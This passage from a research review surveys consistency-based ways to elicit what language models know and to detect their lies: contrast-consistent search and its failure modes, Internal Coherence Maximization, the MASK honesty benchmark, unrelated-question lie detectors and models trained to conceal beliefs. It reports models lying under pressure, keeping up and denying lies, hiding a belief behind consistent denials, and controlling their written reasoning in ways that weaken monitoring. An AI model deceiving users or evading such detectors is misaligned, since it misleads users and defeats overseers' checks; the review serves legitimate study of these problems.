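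The collapse results support the first suggestion more than the second, because the runs that collapsed used no ordinary objective, and L would have penalised a constant answer. But Shafayat and colleagues did include a small penalty for departing from the original model, and He and colleagues tried several strengths of it, without lastingly preventing collapse. Even the combined objective protects only what L measures, and a model that flatters every user in the same way is still consistent. Pres and colleagues present consistency training as a remedy for sycophancy, but they also cite evidence that it can make sycophancy worse in models built to study the problem.

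### Coherence as a way to use what a model knows

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a more theoretical defence. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to all of them together, so coherence is higher when each answer is easier to predict from the others.

In one example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. For burgers, 35% choose mustard and 30% choose mayonnaise; for fries, 35% choose ketchup and 30% choose mayonnaise. Everyone who chooses mayonnaise for one also chooses it for the other, so the probability of mayonnaise for both is 0.3, compared with 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, although mayonnaise is not the most popular choice for either food.

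A program can find coherent answers by repeatedly picking one question and sampling a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Qiu and colleagues show that debate between two copies of a model is a case of this procedure, and that Internal Coherence Maximization, a search for labels that predict one another, is closely related.

Their main theorem is about a method that balances coherence against accuracy on some labelled examples. They prove that a lower bound on the method's accuracy in bad cases is highest when the pretrained model, which they call the prior, is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. A related bound shows why this closeness matters. It depends on B, the number of bits needed to write down all the correct answers using the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives a 50% probability takes one bit, an answer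 at 25% takes two, and an answer near 100% takes almost none. With 10,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the bound guarantees 80% accuracy if B is 100, 37% if B is 1,000, and nothing if B is 2,500 or more.

Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence is enough without labelled examples, because the pretrained model has already learned from a great deal of labelled data, but the theorem does not show this. They also stress that maximising a lower bound does not make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared the method directly with alternatives.

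Their experiments are encouraging but small. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, gave higher probabilities to maths solutions that GPT-5 had written to deceive than to honest ones. When the researchers instead measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. In another experiment, searching for coherent answers raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on 100 grade-school maths problems from 25% to 36%. Accuracy on separate test questions rose from about 30% to 40%.

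Qiu and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to favor a false but coherent set of answers, because most such sets contradict what the model learned in pretraining and so receive a low probability. This helps explain the difference from majority-vote training, where the model that supplies the labels changes with every update. A fixed pretrained model is a more stable standard, like the fixed labels that Shafayat and colleagues used.

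But a fixed model is not a complete safeguard, because a list with the same answer to every question is easy to compress. After a few repetitions, a language model will predict the next one. In preliminary runs, Qiu and colleagues occasionally saw answers collapse onto a narrow set. They reduced the problem by drawing half of each new answer's probability from the model's initial predictions, made before it was given any of the later answers.

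The training results fit the condition that the model's prior be good. When Zuo et al. trained a small model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest. He et al. found that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 when training started from the base model, and later when it started from a version further trained on worked examples. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers.

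He and colleagues recommend using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of a model's prior. They say the test needs no ground truth, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those an answer key would give, so a developer who follows their definition needs the key.

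## Searching for a model's knowledge by logical consistency

Rewarding agreement changes a model, so it is a poor way to find out what the model knew beforehand. Researchers have also used consistency to search inside an unchanged model for something that obeys the laws of logic. They do this because a model's statements are an unreliable guide to what it knows. A model that imitates people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make mistakes that the raters cannot see.

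*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that negating a statement reverses its truth value. A model's activations encode many features of a text, such as its language, tone and last word, but negation shouldn't reverse most of these. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to reverse, so a search for one that does should find what the model represents as true.

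### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe without any labels:

1. Write each question with both possible answers. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of the two is true.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
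4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, and adjust it until the probabilities are as consistent and confident as possible.

The third step, normalisation, is needed because the most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. Without it, the probe could satisfy the rules just by detecting "Yes".

If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of p⁺ and the "No" text a probability of p⁻, training minimises the average over all questions of

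(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of them is 0. The method needs both parts because a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would have no consistency loss, and one that answered 0 to everything would have no confidence loss. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.3, the loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.8, which counts as a yes because it is above 0.5.

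The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against an answer key and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe a method that doesn't need an answer key. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that both are true is false. The group where the probe puts this combined statement is therefore the false one, provided the model interprets "and" correctly.

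The researchers tested six models, all from 2021 or earlier, on ten sets of questions with two possible answers each. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the question sets. The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Its accuracy also varied about half as much from one prompt wording to another.

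In another test, the researchers put absurd answers in front of the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models stayed about as accurate as before, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it seemed to detect knowledge that the model's output did not reflect. However, putting correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the text was strange, not because the model was imitating falsehoods.

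### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two rules do not single out knowledge, because for every yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe detects that feature and has the lowest possible loss.

The proof takes two lines. Let h be any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, for example 1 if the question has an even number of words. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then

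(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.

The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's final answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. This probe would answer no to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has three words, even though its consistency and confidence losses are both 0.

A real probe's probabilities never quite reach 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that doesn't require them to. Any probe can be made to match any list of answers, however arbitrary, by replacing each of its two probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from the list. For example, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.1 and 0.7. The first pair adds up to 1.2 and the second to 0.8, so both miss 1 by the same amount and have the same consistency loss. The original confidence loss would change because it slightly favoured low probabilities, but the researchers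 corrected this bias, and the corrected loss stays the same.

This is a mathematical version of the isolation objection to the coherence theory of justification. But the theorems prove only that the arbitrary probes exist, not that training will find one or that the model's activations contain every feature in a form that a simple probe can read. So what the probe detects depends on which feature is easiest to find, and only experiments can determine that.

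### Banana, Shed and Alice

In the first of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. Each contrast pair consisted of one review labelled once as positive and once as negative. With ordinary prompts, the method classified the reviews well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Of 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

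This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and break the consistency rule. The probe must instead detect a combination of the added word and the label:

| Added word | Probability for "positive" | Probability for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the loss is zero. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how a simple probe could do this. Language models appear to represent some combinations of two features separately from the features themselves. Normalisation removes the overall difference between "positive" and "negative" texts but leaves the combination, because the combination has one value for half of the "positive" texts and the other value for the rest.

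Laurito and colleagues sort the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations and normalise each group separately. If one group contains all the Banana prompts, the combination is the same for every "positive" text in that group, so subtracting the group's average removes it. On Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search with distracting words from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on correct answers. They acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from the beliefs it attributes to a character it is simulating.

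In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies. The prompt also said whether she thought the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. Probes on a version of the older T5 model trained to follow instructions were less affected, but they also tended to predict Alice's opinion when the prompt repeated it several times.

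The researchers caution that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs at all. A probe that checked whether the label matched the word "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice would give the same results.

They therefore also tried a version in which the text did not state Alice's view of the passage being classified. The task was to choose the passage's topic, and worked examples showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics well. This result may be less general, since Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models, and two other unsupervised methods that Farquhar and colleagues tried mostly gave the correct topic.

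### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by adding a stronger requirement than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model's outputs instead of its activations. It searches for true-or-false labels for a set of unlabelled statements such that the labels predict one another. The researchers then train the model on these labels or show them to it as examples.

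To measure how well a set of labels fits together, the software takes each statement in turn, shows the model all the others with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to that statement's label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the set's mutual predictability.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
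- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Suppose two pairs of statements compare how harmless things are, one pair comparing honesty with lying and the other comparing correct code with hacking. There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false. Only four remain if one statement in each pair must be true and A cannot be more harmless than B while B is more harmless than A. One of these sets of labels favours honesty and hacking, and another favours lying and correct code. Neither follows a single principle, so the labels within each set are hard to predict from one another. A third set favours lying and hacking, which is consistent only if "harmless" means its opposite, so the model gives it a lower probability than the set that favours honesty and correct code. Logic allows both of these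 last two sets, so the choice between them depends on the model's understanding of the word.

The complete score is

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α is a weight that the researchers initially set to 50. Their formula counts each contradiction twice, once in each order. At this weight, a contradiction therefore costs about as much as a fall in the probability of a single label from 90% to 86%. Such a weak penalty leaves many contradictions in place, so the search also repairs them directly:

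1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick another statement, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled, and give it the label that the model considers more likely in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two statements and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger falls and declines as the search goes on.

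The search can return to statements it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. When the researchers deliberately started it with wrong labels, final accuracy fell only moderately.

### Matching the answer key

Wen and colleagues used the method on three tasks with pretrained Llama 3.1 models from 2024. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca contains pairs of replies to a user's request. The table compares models trained on different labels and includes the best result from contrast-consistent search.

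| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on external labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) | 53.0% |

The reference labels for Alpaca are majority votes among four people. Wen and colleagues report that ICM matched training on these labels too.

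Logical rules mattered less than mutual predictability, but they were essential on some tasks. Without them, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell moderately, and the search on Alpaca almost always ended by giving every statement the same label, the same kind of collapse as in majority-vote training. The rule that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true prevents this collapse.

Wen and colleagues' results also fit Qiu and colleagues' condition that the pretrained model be good. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than the reference labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but not with the 70-billion-parameter one.

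The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, without human labels. ICM labelled 5,000 comparisons between pairs of outputs, and the researchers used these to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained another assistant the same way, but with the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two scored about the same on average, with the unsupervised assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and coding. The scores came from Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison shows that this reward model rated the two assistants about equally, but it is weaker evidence that people would.

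### Perfectly consistent human labels

In another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Wen and colleagues chose this task because language models are much better at it than people. Five human annotators were 60% accurate on the test pairs, while ICM was 80% accurate, which again matched training on the answer key.

The human labels were perfectly consistent. The logical rule for this task is that if post A is more likely to be the man's, then post B is not, and anyone who chooses one post from each pair satisfies it. Tossing a coin for each pair would also produce perfectly consistent labels, with an accuracy of about 50%. Labels that are 50%, 60% and 80% accurate can all satisfy the rule perfectly, so an evaluator who had only this rule could not have known that the model's labels were better than the annotators'.

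ICM did better than the annotators because the model had already learned how men's and women's writing tends to differ. To show what happens when the model lacks the relevant concept, Wen and colleagues constructed a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions asked only which poem was better, so the model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. The result shows that a search for coherent labels will find a concept only if the concept is prominent, or salient, in the model. A reader also could not have told from the labels that they followed a different standard of quality.

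### How much the search contributes

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods work nearly as well on the same data. Even showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The random labels carry no information about the right answers, so they presumably help by showing the model what kind of task it faces.

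A slightly more elaborate method uses the model's first answers as examples for a second round and removes contradictions after each round. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap. These results suggest that standard tests are easy to pass, because a pretrained model needs only a little help to apply what it already knows.

The advantage of correct labels became clear with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels improved by around ten points. Most of the unsupervised methods did not improve, and some collapsed to 50% to 55% accuracy. The researchers did not test ICM with the larger set. They suggest that larger training runs teach a model new things, which it cannot learn from its own labels.

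They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule was supposed to be that two different answers cannot both be true, but the software took its consistency relations from the answer key. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The software required all four to have the same label, so a model that knew only that London is a capital could mark all four as false. This leak probably explains only part of ICM's success on TruthfulQA, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules.

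Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself, although they used Wen and colleagues' software and confirmed the settings with them. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished with 256 examples. Someone with an answer key could have stopped the search when accuracy peaked, but ICM is meant for cases where there is no answer key.

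### Harder tests

In these experiments, true and false statements were about equally common, every question had an answer, and no other feature of the data was more prominent than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these advantages. They tested contrast-consistent search and several related methods on Llama 3.1 models. In place of ICM, they fed a model's answers back to it as examples, which takes less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels.

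For the first test, they took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a statement that a professor agreed with one, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Less prominent distractions had smaller effects. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and rewriting it in another tense by less than two. The remedy by Laurito and colleagues, which had worked against random words, did not appreciably change the effect of the professor's opinion.

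This can also happen without a planted distraction. Canavan and colleagues also used political claims labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a claim was factually correct, nearly every method produced answers that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy, so an evaluator who trusted such a method would have mistaken political leaning for accuracy.

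The second test varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. Unbalanced data should be a problem for contrast-consistent search because its normalisation step separates the texts that call a solution true from those that call it false, and subtracts each group's average. If every solution is correct, the first group contains only true statements and the second only false ones, so the subtraction removes the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the labels. Contrast-consistent search did much worse when all the solutions in the training data were correct. By the same reasoning it should have failed when they were all incorrect, but it did about as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it.

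For the third test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the opinions middling scores. They calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. This share approaches 100% if a method is confident only about the maths, and is 50% if its scores for maths and opinions are distributed in the same way. It was below 60% for every unsupervised method, even though some separated correct from incorrect solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

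*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the tests, describes how two of the methods went wrong. Contrast-consistent search learned to tell mathematics from politics. The method that reuses the model's answers as examples marked all the politically liberal opinions as correct. These labels are quite coherent, since anyone who has seen a few of them can predict the rest.

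Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they combined up to 256 different probes into an ensemble, hoping that at least some would track the truth. They added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the group on more than half of the examples. Second, they trained a probe partly by contrast-consistent search and partly on easy labelled questions about which of two numbers is larger. Some combinations helped on some data, but no method did well on all the tests. For example, some ensembles were the only methods whose answers about the political claims did not mainly follow political leaning, but the same ensembles failed on a set of online comments, where they detected general toxicity when prompted about sexual explicitness.

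Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and some of the data were artificial. They concede that few real applications would mix school mathematics with political opinions.

### Is truth the most prominent feature?

Defenders of these methods can accept the theorem about arbitrary features and reply that a model's internal representation of truth is usually easy to find. Telling true statements from false ones helps a model predict many kinds of text, so training should make that representation prominent. Burns and colleagues found that their probe sometimes worked after training on a single contrast pair.

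Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. Applied to the differences between the two activations in each pair, it was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. They concluded that truth is a salient feature. Farquhar and colleagues found in their own experiments that the two methods mostly gave the same answers, and concluded that the consistency rule contributes very little.

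Both conclusions may be right. Laurito and colleagues show that a feature varies strongly across these differences if it takes large and opposite values in the two texts of a pair. The standard technique therefore also favours confident and consistent features, without an explicit rule to do so, which is why it picked out Banana and Shed. Either method will find the truth if it is the most prominent feature, but the consistency rule does not help when another feature is more prominent.

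The prompt also affects which feature is most prominent. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that Chinchilla's activations separated true from false answers better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret the questions literally and avoid common myths. The instruction doesn't change which answers are true. Without an answer key, an evaluator could not know which prompt works better.

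Another reply is that only a few features of a model are likely to behave like knowledge, so researchers could find them all and then work out which one is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this idea to Burns's *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits…* (2022), but they doubt that there would be so few. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be roughly consistent.

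For the same reason, they doubt that adding more rules of logic would solve the problem. Requiring beliefs to follow from one another would exclude Banana and Shed, since the words were assigned at random, but not the beliefs of a sensible but mistaken person, including those of a human observer whom the model had learned to imitate. The researchers present this as speculation about future methods, and models might store their own knowledge in a recognisably different way.

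### Failures that leave no trace

This kind of method is most useful where nobody knows the correct answers, so users could not tell a failure from a success. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using one to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method tracked how respectable the systems' behaviour looked instead of whether it was legal, its answers would still be confident and consistent. Users might discover the mistake only after serious harm.

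Comparing several probes would reveal some failures. In the experiment with Banana and Shed, some probes identified the added word and others didn't, although they differed only in their starting values. An evaluator could have seen from this, without an answer key, that the probes were not all detecting the same thing. But when the prompts stated Alice's opinion, nearly all the probes tracked it, so adding more probes would only have produced more agreement.

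Farquhar and colleagues propose a more direct check, which is to plant a distraction and see whether the probe follows it. The evaluator knows where the planted words or opinions are, so this requires no ground truth about the questions themselves. A probe that follows Alice's opinion is unsafe to use, but one that ignores it may still follow distractions that nobody has thought to test.

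## Detecting lies by comparing a model's statements

Evaluators can also look for lies by comparing what a model says on different occasions, which doesn't require reading its activations. Detectives do the same with suspects, but psychologists have found that it works less well than most people assume.

### Consistency in human witnesses

Both laypeople and professionals take inconsistency as a sign of lying, according to the review *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*. They may look for contradictions within one statement, between repeated statements by one person, or between members of a group. But people are generally poor at detecting lies. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* cites an analysis of many earlier studies in which people distinguished truths from lies with 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

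Liars can stay consistent by preparing a story and repeating it. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier studies with repeated interviews found liars no less consistent than truth tellers, presumably for this reason. An honest witness has to reconstruct the event from memory, so may add or omit details from one interview to the next.

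*The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Details that appeared in both accounts were accurate 95% of the time, compared with 93% for details that appeared only in the first account and 87% for those added in the second. Only contradictory details, which were rare, were much less accurate, at 49%. An interviewer who treats every change in a story as suspicious will therefore distrust many accurate witnesses.

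Masip and colleagues designed an interview to counter liars who simply repeat a story. Guilty participants committed a mock crime and then claimed to have been doing something innocent. The interviewer asked about central and peripheral details of this alibi, pressed for quick answers, and repeated the interview a week later without warning. Liars who invent details on the spot should find it harder to repeat them.

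A language model usually has no memory of other conversations, so an evaluator can question it again without its earlier answers affecting the new ones. If it made up a lie to suit the first conversation, it will probably give a different answer in the second. But it can repeat the same false story every time if it learned that story in training.

### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

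*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to test honesty. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives when the prompt doesn't push it to lie, provided that this answer fits its answers to related questions.

In most consistency checks, agreement is indirect evidence of something else, such as accuracy. In lie detection, a match between what a model believes and what it says is close to what honesty means. An evaluator with a perfect record of a model's beliefs could therefore tell whether it was being honest without knowing whether those beliefs were true. The weak point of this approach is how the evaluator measures the beliefs.

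Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page with a leaderboard for the benchmark, gives the example of asking whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. A complete test could run like this:

1. Ask the question three times under neutral conditions. If the answers differ, the model has no stable belief.
2. Ask two related questions once each, such as whether woolly mammoths are extinct. If either answer conflicts with the first, the model again has no stable belief.
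3. Put the model under pressure, for example by telling it to promise visitors a live mammoth in an advertisement for the zoo.
4. Have another language model extract the claim about mammoths from each response, and let software compare the claims.

The possible results show how the benchmark separates honesty from accuracy:

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
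| No mammoths | No mammoths | Honest | Accurate |
| No mammoths | Mammoths | Lie | Accurate |
| No mammoths | Avoids the question | Evasive, not a lie | Accurate |
| Mammoths | Mammoths | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Unstable | Either | No belief, not a lie | Inaccurate |

A model that says the zoo has mammoths passes the honesty test if it believes this. It should pass, because an honest mistake is not a lie. A high honesty score therefore does not show that what a model says about the world is true.

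The final score is the share of items on which the model did not lie, so unstable beliefs raise it. If a model answered every yes-or-no question by coin toss, its three direct answers would match a quarter of the time, and both related answers would fit them in a quarter of those cases, so it would appear to have a belief on one item in 16. Its statements under pressure would contradict that belief half the time, so it would be counted as lying on about 3% of these items and score 97% for honesty. It would do worse on items that state the relevant facts in the prompt and skip the belief check, which make up 27% of the leaderboard's test set. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that evasions and missing beliefs account for roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model.

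### Scores on MASK

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 items. Grok 2 lied on 63% of them, GPT-4o on 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models also had stable beliefs more often. This could account for some of the negative correlation, because the scoring never counts a model as lying when it has no stable belief.

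To check their method, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated results matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. The second check is weaker evidence, since a model that gives false answers under neutral conditions may give them here too.

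Newer models' scores vary widely. The best score on the leaderboard is 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95%, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. The models named so far all date from 2025 or earlier. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports a score of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

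*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, reports results for seven newer models. Most fit the earlier pattern in which models trained with more computing power are less honest, but two were much more honest than the pattern predicts and were also among the most accurate.

Honesty can also get worse from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was more likely than they were to follow instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm.

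Some developers have changed what counts as a lie. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5, on a version of the benchmark that doesn't count statements made in obvious role-play. A critical post on LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, gives a rate of 71.9% for the company's earlier model Grok Code Fast 1. Because the grading rule changed, comparing these figures doesn't show how much the models improved.

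There is a good case for the change, because an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. Ren and colleagues also require an intention to deceive, but they try to ensure it by choosing realistic scenarios rather than testing for it in each response. It is hard to decide which role-play is obvious, because a model told to play a salesperson may be following a script but still deceives a customer who believes it.

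### Asking unrelated questions

MASK can be used only if the evaluator knows which fact to ask about. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, tried to detect lies by asking the same questions whatever the lie was about. They hypothesized that a model that has just lied will answer the next question differently, even if that question is unrelated to the lie.

After a suspect statement, the researchers asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Some were about lying, some were factual, and others had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They reset the conversation between questions so that one answer could not influence another. A simple classifier then compared the pattern of answers with patterns that followed known lies and known honest statements. This method is looser than a search for contradictions because no answer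 has to conflict with the original statement.

The researchers trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie or be honest. On other topics it separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. It also did well on most of the models they had trained to lie. For lies that GPT-3.5 told to achieve a goal, such as a pet seller's false claims about a dog's health, the AUROC was 0.76. When the model agreed with a wrong answer the user had suggested, the AUROC was only 0.42, which is worse than chance. Using the probabilities of yes and no instead of the answers raised it to 0.74.

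More direct questioning would have failed. Like the human liars who repeat their stories, GPT-3.5 stuck to its lies in more than 80% of cases when the researchers asked follow-up questions about them, and it never admitted to lying when they asked "Did you just lie?"

The classifier may have detected a model's tendency to keep lying more than the lie it had just told. Its scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how likely the model was to lie in its next responses. It could miss a model that lied once and then answered honestly, and raise a false alarm about one that was ready to lie but had not yet lied. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying.

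### Lie detectors and models trained to lie

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on models they had instructed to lie and models they had trained to conceal something. One was an updated version of the unrelated-questions method, retrained for each model. Two were probes, and the fourth was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning.

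In tests of instructed lies on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. But three did much worse on the 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal something. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
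|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Training probably does not fully explain the poor results. When the researchers used instructions to produce one of the same concealed behaviours, the unrelated questions and the first probe still performed poorly, so they apparently fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The probe that used the question "did you lie?" did well on the instructed version, so training seems to be responsible for its poor results on the trained one.

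The language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score overstates its ability, because the researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They had little choice, since proving that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test set of confirmed lies can contain only lies that some method can already detect.

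This way of confirming beliefs follows a suggestion by Smith and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues note that Smith's group considered it inadequate for models whose reasoning is not transparent. That limitation may already matter, because Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

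### A false story told every time

One of the models Cooney and colleagues trained acts on the belief that the user is female. When a user asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form of "pleased". When asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information.

A test like MASK would find no lie here, because it relies on a neutral question to remove the reason to lie, and this model gives the same denial with or without pressure. Semantic entropy would also be low, since asking three times produces three matching denials.

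The translation reveals the belief because the model uses the information in a task that doesn't ask about it. This fits Ren and colleagues' idea that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will not only say so, but also send a traveller there when asked for directions to the capital. Comparing statements with behaviour can thus expose a false story even when the model's answers to direct questions are all consistent with it.

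Cooney and colleagues used such tasks to check whether the training had created a belief or only a habit of giving certain answers. On new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, their two versions of the model used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of cases on average. An earlier model from another group, also trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The researchers also examined seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a detector fails on such a model, it may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying.

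A model's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to its beliefs. A model can do many tasks without using the hidden belief, so a single neutral translation proves nothing. The evaluator must also guess which belief to look for, and a model could act in line with its false statements.

### A reporter that answers as a person would

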